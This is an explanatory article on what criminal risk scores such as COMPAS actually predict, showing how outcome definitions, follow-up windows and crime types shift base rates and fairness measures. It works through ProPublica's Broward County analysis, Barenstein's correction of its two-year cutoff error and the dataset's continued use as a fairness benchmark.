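# What a criminal risk score predicts: how the follow-up window, the type of crime, and arrest or conviction change its meaning

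## What a risk score predicts and how its outcome is defined

A criminal risk score is a number or category that ranks people by their estimated chance of a defined future event, such as a new arrest within two years. Judges consult these scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial and, in some places, when sentencing. Prisons and parole authorities use them to sort people for treatment and release, and probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Hundreds of these tools exist, built by companies, academics and non-profit organisations.

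*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method for building a risk score. Developers search past records for facts about people, such as age, criminal record or job history, that correlate with the event they want to predict. They give each fact points according to the strength of the correlation. The sum of a person's points corresponds to an estimated likelihood of the event. A judge or officer sees this total, or a label such as "high risk" that covers a range of totals. Most American jurisdictions leave the final decision to the judge, though Kentucky has released some low-risk defendants automatically.

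The label "high risk" means different things in different tools. One study that Bao and colleagues cite compared several tools and found that the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%. Part of that spread arises because local officials choose where to cut the scale. But the tools also differ in the event they predict, which is harder to see from a courtroom. A tool that predicts any arrest within three years and one that predicts a conviction for violence within one year can both rate the same person "high."

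The outcome definition is the rule for who counts as having reoffended. Developers fit the score's points to it, and evaluators later test the score against it or against another definition they have data for. A poor definition is easy to miss, because a score can do well on every test against an outcome that nobody cares much about.

### The parts of an outcome definition

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics lists three things that any measure of reoffending needs: a starting event, a kind of failure to look for, and a follow-up period. A more detailed definition helps for risk scores, because two definitions can agree on all three and still differ on which crimes are included and how to count people who are locked up for part of the period.

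*Recidivism* (Das and Butts, 2026), a June 2026 paper from John Jay College in New York, lists four official indicators that the American justice system relies on: a new arrest, a new conviction, a new prison term, and the revocation of probation or parole. Das and Butts observe that agencies tend to use whatever data they can easily get, so police departments count arrests, probation offices count revocations and prison administrators count readmissions. Pretrial tools often add a fifth event, failure to appear in court. Courts accept preventing flight as a ground for detention, and a missed hearing serves as a loose proxy for flight, since people also miss hearings because of work, transport or confusion about the schedule.

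The definition also sets which crimes count. General recidivism covers almost any new offence, apart from listed exclusions, while violent recidivism covers only the offences on a list that differs between systems. Some definitions count only felonies, the more serious class of crime in American law.

Excluding arrests for probation and parole violations barely changed the ten-year rearrest rate in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (Antenangeli and Durose, 2021). The share of released prisoners with at least one arrest was 81.9% with those arrests counted and 80.5% without them. The difference was small because nearly everyone arrested for a violation was also arrested for something else during those ten years. The same exclusion would probably matter more in a one-year window, which leaves much less time for a second arrest.

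The date on which follow-up starts also determines who is in the data. For a prisoner, follow-up usually starts on the day of release, and for a defendant it starts on the day of scoring or of release before trial. A study of everyone released from prison in a given year will include many people who cycle in and out on short sentences. The Council on Criminal Justice's *New National Recidivism Report*, a brief from an American think tank, contrasts such cohorts with studies that follow individuals and find much lower rates of return to prison. In one of those studies, a third or fewer of the people sent to prison for the first time committed new offences. Developers who based their estimate on a release cohort would overstate the risk of a typical first-time prisoner.

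The follow-up window is the period in which a new event counts. Among the prisoners whom Antenangeli and Durose followed, 43% had a new arrest within one year, 66% within three, 75% within five and 82% within ten. The share rose more slowly over time but never stopped rising during those ten years. The proportion of rearrests that a short window misses depends on the group being followed. Das and Butts describe a US Sentencing Commission study of people who went on federal probation in 2005. Just over a third had a new arrest within eight years, and the median time to that arrest was 21 months, so a one-year window would have missed more than half of those arrested.

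Reconviction is hard to measure within a fixed follow-up period because courts are slow. Someone arrested in the eleventh month may not get a verdict until well into the second year, after a one-year follow-up has ended. In its online tool, the *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics therefore counts a person as reconvicted if an arrest during the follow-up period led to a conviction. Counting only verdicts reached during that period would give a lower figure for the same people and the same crimes.

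The outcome also depends on time at risk, the part of the window in which the person was free and police could have arrested them. Suppose a parole officer sends a woman back to prison in her second month for a technical violation, a breach of supervision rules such as missing appointments. If she stays there for the rest of the year with no new arrest, a simple one-year definition counts her as a success. An analyst could exclude her, extend her window by the time she spent in prison, or still count her as a success, and each choice gives a slightly different rearrest rate. The problem is worse before trial. Defendants whom a judge keeps in jail have no outcome at all, so developers can fit and test a score only on the people whom judges released.

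With no imposed standard, American states define recidivism in different ways. *50 States, 1 Goal*, a brief from the CSG Justice Center, which serves state governments, gives the definition behind each state's published rate. About two thirds of the states, including Arizona, count any return to state prison within three years. Arizona reports a rate of 32%. Georgia also reports 32%, but counts only new felony convictions. North Carolina reports 33%, over two years. The three rates are nearly equal, but they measure different things, so they can't be used to compare the three prison systems directly.

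### From offence to conviction

Every official event, such as an arrest or a conviction, results from a chain of decisions. Following one offence through that chain shows what each definition of the outcome leaves out. Suppose a man leaves prison in January and breaks a neighbour's jaw in a quarrel that October.

An offence that nobody reports and no officer happens to come across leaves no record, so the person who committed it counts as not having reoffended. The US National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) cites the national victimisation survey, which found that victims or others told the police about just 40% of violent victimisations and 33% of property victimisations in 2020. The report adds that official records capture the most serious crimes reasonably well, so the missing offences are mainly less serious ones. Police have to find crimes that have no complaining victim,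 such as drug possession, so where they look has a large effect on whose offences are recorded.

If the neighbour does call, police still have to identify the man and decide to arrest him. If they do so in November, he counts under every rearrest definition with a window of a year or more. If they find him the following February, the offence falls within a one-year window but the arrest does not. Police may also arrest the wrong man, perhaps because he has a record and lives nearby, in which case someone who did nothing counts as a reoffender. Arrest is a proxy, a recorded event used in place of the crime itself, and it may be a worse proxy for some groups than for others.

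After an arrest, prosecutors drop some cases for lack of evidence. They may also steer a person towards treatment, and Das and Butts note that states differ in how readily they do this, especially for young people and people with mental illnesses. In either case the man has a charge but no conviction, so he has reoffended under a rearrest definition but not under a reconviction definition, whether or not he broke the jaw.

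If the case goes on, it may end in dismissal or acquittal. Most convictions come through a plea bargain, which may involve a lesser charge, and this affects any outcome that depends on the type of crime. The Bureau's data contain only the original charges, because states differ in how they track later changes, so an assault that ends in a plea to disorderly conduct still counts as a violent offence. If the outcome were defined by the crime of conviction, the same act would count as a public order offence, and the man would no longer count as a violent recidivist.

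Each step so far has removed people from the count of those who reoffend, but counting returns to prison can add some back. If the neighbour refuses to testify and the prosecutor drops the case, the man's parole officer can still report a breach of his conditions, and he can go back to prison with no new conviction. Evidence reviewed by the National Academies committee suggests that many, possibly most, of the events recorded as technical violations are new crimes. Others are missed meetings or failed drug tests, and prison databases seldom show which are which.

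That ambiguity has changed the result of at least one study. The committee describes 2017 research by Harding and colleagues in which a prison sentence had no effect on later reoffending measured by new convictions, but did have an effect when reoffending was measured by new imprisonment. The researchers traced the difference to technical violations, which depend at least as much on how officers supervise people as on how those people behave.

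### One cohort, three measures

The effect of the outcome definition is easiest to see when different definitions are applied to the same people. The latest group of state prisoners followed by the Bureau of Justice Statistics left prison in 2012, according to its *Recidivism and Reentry* page. The Bureau sampled about 92,100 people to represent about 408,300 released in 34 states after serving a sentence of a year or more. It used a fingerprint-based number to match each person to state and FBI criminal records. The FBI records matter because they include arrests in other states. The Bureau's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) shows that 11% had an arrest outside the releasing state within five years. A study limited to one state's records would miss those arrests, though some of the same people will also have been arrested in the releasing state.

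The table gives the cumulative shares that the National Academies committee reproduces. The number of states falls from row to row because some could not supply court or prison data.

| Event after release | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% | 34 |
| Arrest that led to a conviction | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% | 31 |
| Return to prison, for a new sentence or a violation | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21 |

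Either a fifth or seven in ten of these people reoffended, depending on how reoffending is defined. The three-year rate of return to prison, the most common state measure, is only slightly higher than the one-year arrest rate, so someone who saw only those two numbers might well think they measured the same thing.

The rows also move at different speeds. After one year the reconviction figure is about 62% of the rearrest figure, after three years 73%, and after five years 77%. Slow courts are the obvious explanation, but the Bureau dates a conviction by the arrest that led to it, so delay should not matter much. A better explanation is that people accumulate arrests. The 409,300 prisoners released in 2008 had an estimated 2.2 million arrests over ten years, by the count of Antenangeli and Durose, or more than five per person, and each arrest is another chance for one to end in a conviction.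 This also means that 77% should not be read as the share of arrests that lead to conviction, which is probably lower. (The changing set of states makes all these ratios rough in any case.)

Narrowing the type of crime has as large an effect as changing which event counts. Within five years, 70.8% of the 2012 group were arrested for any offence, but 28.3% were arrested for a violent one. The most common category was public order, at 54.1%. Most of that came from "other public order", a residual group that covers parole and probation violations, contempt of court, missed court dates and disorderly conduct, among other things. A five-year score for violent arrest therefore predicts a rarer event than a one-year score for any arrest.

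Trends also depend on the measure. The Council on Criminal Justice compared the 2012 group with prisoners released in 2005. The five-year rearrest rate fell from 77% to 71%, while the three-year rate of return to prison fell from about 50% to 39%. Over the same years, at least two dozen states limited or banned reimprisonment for technical violations, which could explain much of the larger fall in returns to prison even if released people behaved no differently. The Bureau warns against comparing its cohorts directly because the prison population changed, more states joined and the records improved.

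The choice of outcome and follow-up window also changes the differences between racial groups. In the 2012 group, 74.0% of Black prisoners and 69.5% of white prisoners had a new arrest within five years, but 20.1% of each had returned to prison within one year. Hispanic prisoners had a higher rearrest rate than white prisoners after one year (38.9% against 35.1%) but a lower one after five (66.9% against 69.5%).

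Das and Butts argue that official recidivism records reflect the racial and class disparities of each stage of the criminal process, so tools built on them perpetuate racial disparities even when their statistics are accurate. They also want agencies to track desistance, the gradual process by which people stop offending. Under a yes-or-no measure, a former armed robber who commits one misdemeanour counts as a failure, although the change may be a large improvement. Their criticism of yes-or-no measures seems right, and it applies to nearly every score in use. Their claim about race is harder to judge from recidivism tables, because it depends on how much arrests differ from actual offending in each group, which arrest tables don't show.

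Their remedy is also hard to put into practice, as they acknowledge, because the agencies that hold data on housing, health, schooling and work do not readily share it, least of all with the police and the courts. The National Academies committee asks for changes that developers could make with the records they already have: naming the exact official act that counts as reoffending, and reporting the frequency and seriousness of new offences and the time until the first one alongside the yes-or-no figure.

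### Base rates and the measures of fairness

The base rate is the share of all people scored who go on to have the outcome. Each percentage in the cohort table is a base rate for a different definition of the outcome. The base rate matters because the usual tests of whether a score treats groups fairly all depend on it, though not always explicitly.

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores 1,000 people and flags 450 as higher risk. Two years later, 450 of the 1,000 have a new arrest.

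| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as higher risk | 270 | 180 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 370 | 550 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, which is 270 out of 450, or 60%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool had flagged. It is also 270 out of 450, because the tool flagged the same number of people as were later arrested. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool had flagged, which is 180 out of 550, or about 33%.

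PPV and FPR both depend on the same 180 mistaken flags, but they matter to different people. A judge looking at a flag wants to know the PPV, which is how often flags turn out right. The FPR matters to a person who will stay out of trouble, because it is the chance that the tool flags them anyway. The public argument over COMPAS, a commercial score widely used in the United States, was largely between people who relied on one measure and people who relied on the other.

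AUC and calibration describe the whole scale of scores. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random person who has the outcome was scored higher than a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has only two levels, flagged and not flagged, and its AUC is about 0.64 if ties count as half. A score is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. To check this in the example, one could split the table by race, for instance, and see whether 60% of the flagged people in each group had a new arrest, and whether the arrest rates of unflagged people also matched across groups.

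PPV, TPR, FPR and the base rate are not free to vary independently. Write p for the base rate and N for the number of people. The tool correctly flags TPR × p × N people. By the definition of PPV, for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiply the two to get the number of mistaken flags, and divide by the (1 − p) × N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, leaving:

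FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The first factor is the odds of the outcome, which don't depend on the tool. If PPV and TPR stay at 0.6, as in the table, the other two factors multiply to 0.4. With a base rate of 45%, the odds are 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the false positive rate is about 33%, as before. With a base rate of 20%, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the false positive rate is 10%. Among 1,000 people, 200 would then have the outcome, and the tool would flag 120 of them and 80 of the other 800.

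If changing the outcome changes the base rate, the identity implies that at least one of PPV, TPR and FPR must also change, but it does not determine which. In the example, keeping PPV at 0.6 when the outcome becomes much rarer would be hard, because the AUC would have to rise from 0.64 to 0.75. If the tool kept its TPR and FPR instead, its PPV would fall to about 0.31.

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. This matters for fairness because a larger share of the people who stay out of trouble will be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The size of the gap depends on the base rates, which depend on how the outcome is defined.

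Real base rates from the 2012 cohort can illustrate this. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 for every group. (The earlier PPV of 0.6 would be worse than flagging people at random when 70% or more have the outcome.) If the outcome is any arrest within five years, the false positive rate is about 43% for Black prisoners and 34% for white prisoners. If the outcome is return to prison within one year, both rates are about 4%, because the two base rates are equal. An auditor comparing false positive rates would therefore find a racial gap under the first definition but not the second.

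The follow-up window alone can change which group has the higher false positive rate. With the same imaginary tool and any arrest as the event, the rate after one year is about 10% for Hispanic prisoners and 8% for white prisoners. After five years, it is about 30% for Hispanic prisoners and 34% for white prisoners. PPV and TPR are held the same for both groups and both windows. In a real tool they would vary, and a difference in PPV between groups could widen or close the gap in false positive rates, so an audit has to report all three measures for the outcome the score is supposed to predict.

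## COMPAS in Broward County: a two-year outcome and how it was counted

Much of the public argument over false positive rates and positive predictive values goes back to COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial set of risk scores from Northpointe, now called Equivant. The county used it mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial.

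The scores come from 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records, according to ProPublica, the American non-profit newsroom whose 2016 article *Machine Bias* made COMPAS famous. Northpointe told ProPublica that the inputs include education and employment but kept the calculation secret. Each pretrial defendant in Broward received at least three scores, for risk of recidivism, violence and failure to appear. All three run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

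### From the vendor's wording to a yes or no

ProPublica asked the county sheriff for every COMPAS score from 2013 and 2014 and received scores for 18,610 people. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods article ProPublica published with its main story in May 2016, explains how they decided who had reoffended.

Northpointe had described the outcome in two ways. Its guide for practitioners describes it as "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years" of the screening. Its 2009 validation study counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing." The first is an offence, which nobody can count directly. The second falls between arrest and conviction, so it excludes people whom the police release without charge but includes people whose charges a court later dismisses.

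ProPublica took the 2009 wording to mean a crime that led to a jail booking and happened after the crime for which the person was scored. To find that earlier crime, the reporters looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the screening, and they excluded people for whom they found none. They did not count traffic tickets or some municipal ordinance violations, although driving with an expired licence, a misdemeanour, did count. They also ignored charges that came after the screening for crimes committed before it. Without that rule, a man charged a month after his release with an old burglary would have counted as reoffending.

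ProPublica did not count arrests for missing a court date either. That makes sense for a score meant to predict new crimes, and COMPAS has a separate scale for failure to appear, which ProPublica did not test. But the analysis leaves out one of the events that matter most when a judge decides on release. For violent recidivism, the reporters used the FBI's category, which includes murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

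The follow-up window was two years from the screening, not counting time in jail or prison. The reporters collected new arrests up to 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website and matched them to scores by name and date of birth. They found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. The count probably misses some new arrests, because an arrest in Miami, one county to the south, would presumably not appear in Broward's court records.

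### What the two-year count showed

The reporters treated any score above "low" as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The table gives the main results, with percentages calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

| Outcome and group | People | Base rate | PPV | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
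| Any new arrest, all | 7,214 | 45.1% | 61% | 32% | 63% |
| Any new arrest, Black defendants | 3,696 | 51.4% | 63% | 45% | 72% |
| Any new arrest, white defendants | 2,454 | 39.4% | 59% | 23% | 52% |
| Violent arrest, all | 6,454 | 11.4% | 20% | 28% | 53% |
| Violent arrest, Black defendants | 3,178 | 13.9% | 21% | 38% | 62% |
| Violent arrest, white defendants | 2,265 | 9.1% | 17% | 18% | 37% |

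Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

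The violent score has the same racial pattern and a much lower positive predictive value, and most of the drop from 61% to 20% comes from the base rate. ProPublica's main article called the score "remarkably unreliable" because only one in five of the people it flagged had a violent arrest. Rearranging the identity from the previous section shows the base rate's effect. The odds that a flagged person has the outcome equal the odds for everyone multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

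The odds of any new arrest were 0.82, since 3,251 people had one and 3,963 did not. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.94 gives 1.59, which corresponds to a positive predictive value (PPV) of 61%. For violent arrests the likelihood ratio is almost the same, 1.89, but the odds were only 0.13, since 736 people had one and 5,718 did not. The product is 0.24, for a PPV of 20%. If violent arrests had been as common as arrests in general, the violent score would also have had a PPV of 61%.

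COMPAS flagged 1,986 people for violence, but only 736 people had a violent arrest, so even a score that included all 736 among that many flags would have had a PPV of 37%. The violent score ranked people about as well as the general one. ProPublica reports a concordance (a version of the AUC that accounts for when each arrest happened) of 65.1% for the violent score and 63.6% for the general score. Northpointe had found 68% for its general score in 2009, and described values between 60% and 70% as low to moderate accuracy. None of this helps a defendant who stays in jail because of a violence flag, since four in five people with that flag had no violent arrest in two years.

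### Two versions of the violent data

The rate of violent arrest also depends on which of ProPublica's samples is used. The table above uses the larger one. *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm*, a reproduction of ProPublica's analysis by D-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, shows the code behind that sample. The code keeps everyone who had a violent arrest within 730 days and everyone the reporters could follow for longer than that. A person whose only new arrest was for shoplifting therefore stays in the sample and counts as having no violent arrest.

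Barenstein (2019) points out in an appendix to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the violent recidivism file ProPublica posted for download, with 4,743 people, leaves out people whose new arrests were all non-violent. They should have been counted as people without a new violent arrest. After further filtering, ProPublica used 4,020 people from this file in a regression, and 652 of them (16%) had a violent arrest. The rate in the larger sample is 11%, and the difference is mostly due to the file's smaller denominator.

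The omission probably also makes the score look more accurate. People with a new non-violent arrest tend to have longer criminal records than people with no new arrest. Many of them would therefore have had raised violence scores but no new violent arrest, so leaving them out removes likely false positives. For the same score and the same list of crimes, an analyst using the downloadable file would therefore tend to find a higher base rate, a higher PPV and a lower false positive rate than one using the full sample.

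### The 998 extra arrests

A larger error affects both outcomes. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, but the county's screenings ran to the end of 2014, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The code kept a person if they had been free and under observation for two years, or if they had a new arrest within two years. For example, if the county screened two women in September 2014 and then released them, the code would keep the one with a new arrest in March 2015 but drop the one with no new arrest by April 2016, because her follow-up lasted only about eighteen months.

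Barenstein, an economist, noticed the error by plotting the data by screening date. Among the people in ProPublica's file screened in each quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% had a new arrest within two years. The figure was 99% for the next quarter and 100% for the second half of 2014. The 1% without a new arrest were all screened on 1 April. All 998 people in the file who were screened after the cutoff date had a new arrest.

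Barenstein's correction drops everyone screened after 1 April 2014, whether or not they had a new arrest. The counts for the two versions follow.

| | Published file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 1,216 | 841 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 2,681 | 2,681 |
| All people | 7,214 | 6,216 |
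| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |

The positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by the general score who were counted as reoffending within two years. It is 61% in the published file (2,035 of 3,317) and 52.4% in the corrected file (1,412 of 2,694). The corrected figure agrees with Barenstein's rounded value of 0.52.

The false positive rate is 1,282 out of 3,963 in both files, because it counts only people without a new arrest and the error added nobody to that group. Correcting the error removed 998 people from the denominator of the true positive rate, but the rate stayed at 63%. COMPAS had flagged 62% of those 998 people, almost exactly the share it had flagged among the others with a new arrest. That looks like luck, because the 998 were all rearrested within a shorter period, and people who reoffend sooner could easily have had higher scores.

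The correction therefore doesn't change ProPublica's main finding, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but it does change the figures Northpointe relied on. PPV falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the gap between the two grows from about four points to six. It grows because the error had inflated the number of white defendants with a new arrest by half, and the number of Black defendants with one by about 41%. The gap was just under two standard errors in the published file, so chance was a plausible explanation. In the corrected file it is about 2.7 standard errors.

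The correction also changes what each score from 1 to 10 means. People with a new arrest begin to outnumber those without one at a score of a little over 5 in the published file, but at almost 7 in the corrected file. Barenstein redrew charts from several well-known papers on fairness that show the share of people with a new arrest at each score. He found that the patterns across race and sex held up, but the shares in the original charts were too high.

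Survival analysis avoids the problem by using each person for as long as the records cover them, so a defendant with eighteen months of follow-up contributes eighteen months and then leaves the calculation. With this method, Barenstein estimates that 34% of the full sample had a new arrest by the two-year mark, compared with 46% in ProPublica's published file and 37% in the corrected one. ProPublica had also used survival analysis for part of its work, and found that 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women with "high" scores had a new arrest within two years. A "high" score therefore meant a noticeably lower risk for women than for men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

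ProPublica could also have kept nearly the whole sample by shortening the window to about one year, since the last screenings took place fifteen months before the records ended. But the shorter window would no longer have matched the wording in Northpointe's guide.

The violent data have the same cutoff error, according to Barenstein, who did not calculate corrected figures for them. About 31% of the people with any new arrest in the published file were included by mistake. If the same share applies to the 736 people with a violent arrest, the violent base rate falls from 11% to roughly 8%, and the PPV from 20% to roughly 14%.

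Smaller problems remain in the corrected file. ProPublica left out the last 756 people in its numbered list for no stated reason, and Barenstein left them out too, to keep the files comparable. The file also includes people with no new arrest only if they spent two years outside jail and prison, but it doesn't require this of people with a new arrest. Many people screened in early 2014 failed this requirement because they had served time for the original offence. Moving the cutoff back to mid-January 2014, before this becomes a serious problem, barely changes the base rate, which becomes 36.3%.

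### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Northpointe defended its scores in a 2016 report that relied on positive predictive values instead of false positive rates. In ProPublica's table, 805 Black defendants were flagged but had no new arrest, which is 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest and 37% of the 2,174 whom COMPAS flagged. The same was true of 349 white defendants, or 23% of those without a new arrest and 41% of those flagged. By the first percentage, the false positive rate, the score is much harsher on Black defendants, and by the second it is slightly harsher on white defendants. Northpointe also criticized ProPublica for not reporting overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups (64% for Black and 67% for white defendants).

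Both calculations are correct. The identity in the previous section implies that two groups with base rates of 51% and 39% are unlikely to be equal on both measures. The disagreement was about which kind of equality a court should want, and more data from Broward could not have settled it.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, one of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, published a longer rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. They used a test for bias from educational and psychological testing to check whether defendants with the same score had the same chance of arrest in both groups. By their count, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% for medium scores and 73% and 75% for high scores. The AUC was 0.69 for white and 0.70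 for Black defendants. They found no significant racial difference in the relationship between score and arrest, either for arrests in general or for violent ones.

They also argue that a higher average score for Black defendants is not evidence of bias if those defendants also have more arrests. They criticize ProPublica for inferring a racial difference from a result with a p-value of 0.0578 in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences tend to be statistically significant. This criticism seems fair, though the argument about false positive rates does not depend on that result. Their other objection is that ProPublica reduced a three-level score to two levels. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a judge who must release or detain someone also has only two options, and the gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica moved the cutoff.

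Flores and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection about the population. Northpointe developed the general and violent scales on people under supervision after a conviction, and Flores and colleagues say the scales are appropriate only for that group. The 2009 study mentions probationers but not defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica's original data included people under supervision after a conviction, but its analysis excluded them. If Flores and colleagues are right, the Broward results are weak evidence of how well COMPAS works for the people it was designed for, though they still describe what happened to the defendants the county scored. The rejoinder does not examine Broward's decision to use the scales before trial.

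Neither reply caught the cutoff error, which makes the arrest rates for low, medium and high scores too high. It does not affect the rejoinder's AUCs, because the AUC, like the false positive rate, does not depend on how many people have the outcome. Barenstein's curves for the two files coincide. The rejoinder's analysis of violent crime has a further problem. Flores and colleagues used ProPublica's downloadable violent file, which leaves out people arrested only for non-violent crimes. They report violent base rates of 12% for white and 21% for Black defendants, compared with 9% and 14% in ProPublica's larger sample. The racial gap is therefore nine points instead of five, although both studies used the same records and the same definition of violence.

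Barenstein does not blame the score for this. Northpointe built COMPAS on other data, and nothing suggests that its developers made the same mistake.

### Arrests after the case has closed

A judge who sets bail needs to know what the defendant might do before trial. ProPublica counted new arrests for two years, even if the case that led to the screening had ended long before. Bao and colleagues list this as a defect of the data, arguing that an arrest after the case closes is a new event that calls for a new assessment and a new prediction period. Suppose a man with a medium score pleads guilty three months after his screening, receives probation and is arrested again in month twenty. ProPublica would count that arrest as confirming his score, although no decision about release before trial could have prevented it.

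The two-year window comes from Northpointe's guide. Bao and colleagues note that studies of pretrial tools commonly use a follow-up of one or two years, because the pretrial period lasts two years at most. But many cases end much sooner, and neither ProPublica nor Barenstein reports how many of the new arrests came after the first case had ended.

A pretrial definition would affect the fairness measures differently from the cutoff error. Barenstein's correction removes people from the data, while a pretrial definition would keep them and move some from the group with the outcome to the group without it. Suppose half of the new arrests in the corrected file came after the case had closed, in equal proportion among flagged and unflagged people. The PPV would fall from 52% to 26%, because only 706 of the 2,694 flagged people would have the outcome. The false positive rate would rise from 32%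 to 39%, because another 706 flagged people would count as false positives. So the false positive rate, which the cutoff error did not affect, would change with the window, and it could change by different amounts for Black and white defendants if their cases take different lengths of time.

The crimes counted also fit the pretrial decision badly. Bao and colleagues point out that American courts accept few grounds for pretrial detention other than preventing flight or violent crime. The most quoted Broward results are for the general score, which includes minor misdemeanours. The violent score comes closer to a legal ground for detention, but its base rate within the pretrial period would be lower than the 11% in ProPublica's table, or the figure of about 8% after correcting for the cutoff. The score for failure to appear comes closest to measuring flight, but nobody in this dispute examined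 it.

Detention also affects the count. Bao and colleagues warn that if judges detained more of the people with high scores, the data cover a narrower range of scores, which can distort estimates of how well a tool predicts. A 2018 working paper by Bo Cowgill, which Barenstein cites, found that COMPAS influenced bail decisions in Broward at the cutoffs between risk categories, and that longer detention before trial affects later reoffending. A score can therefore help cause or prevent the arrests that researchers later use to test it.

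### The data as a benchmark

ProPublica posted its data online, and computer scientists working on fairness in machine learning adopted it as a standard test. A typical paper proposes a method for making predictions fairer, trains a model on the Broward data with and without the method, and reports the change in accuracy and in some measure of racial disparity. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao et al., 2021) mainly criticizes this practice.

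Part of their criticism is about the labels. Methods papers generally treat the recorded outcome as the truth and measure fairness against it. Here the outcome is an arrest, the window runs past the end of the case, and people with and without a new arrest had different follow-up. Bao and colleagues attribute the cutoff error to a longer timeframe for people with a new arrest, but the extra people had a shorter one. Race, which these papers use to measure fairness, comes from the sheriff's records, which treat Hispanic as a race alongside Black and white. A method that equalises error rates on such data does so with respect to those records, and its effect on actual reoffending, or on what happens to defendants, is unknown.

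Bao's team also explains why researchers keep using the COMPAS data as a benchmark. The data are free, include people's demographic labels, and are connected to a famous news story. Authors at computer science conferences sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers and need a dataset they can use at once. Reviewers may reject a paper that leaves out a common benchmark, so each new use makes the next more likely. Some authors lose track of what the labels mean. One member of Bao's team had reviewed papers several times that treated a "high risk" prediction as the desirable result because high risk was the "positive" label in the file.

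They advise researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a generic example. Researchers who only need to show that a method works can use a well-designed simulation. Those who want to draw conclusions about courts should work with people who know how the records came about, and expect to wait months for access to better data.

The advice has had a limited effect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, repeats it and adds that a model's true fairness may differ considerably from the fairness measured on biased data. In the same year, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepted the criticism but still published results on COMPAS, warning that the dataset has no reliable ground truth. It explained that its method improved on an earlier one tested on COMPAS, so readers would want the comparison. This is reasonable in a single paper, but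 it is also the mechanism that Bao and colleagues describe. Two years later, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still counted COMPAS among the three most common datasets in the field.

The original error also persists, although filtering on a single date removes it. The software library Responsibly loads a version of the Broward data with one command. The file in its *Demo* has 6,172 people, of whom 45.5% have a new arrest, close to the inflated rate in ProPublica's published file. The demonstration describes the data as including people who either reoffended within two years or spent two years free, which is the faulty rule, and does not mention that it is wrong. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) uses 6,150 rows of the data to test a tool for removing bias, and describes the task as predicting whether "a convicted criminal will reoffend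 in the next two years." The people in those rows were awaiting trial when the county scored them, and the outcome recorded in the file is a later arrest.

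## Twelve outcomes compared in Florida and Kentucky

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) also used the Broward County records, along with records from the state of Kentucky, in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They trained models to predict six kinds of new crime over two follow-up windows, which makes twelve outcomes. They mainly wanted to know whether simple models that a judge can read rank people as well as complex ones. The simple models mostly did, and the best simple and best complex models never differed by more than 0.026 in AUC. The results also allow a comparison of the same people under twelve definitions of reoffending.

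The outcomes are general, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour recidivism, each measured over six months and over two years. The researchers chose these six crime types because the others they considered were even rarer. The types overlap, so a new felony drug charge counts towards the general, drug and felony outcomes.

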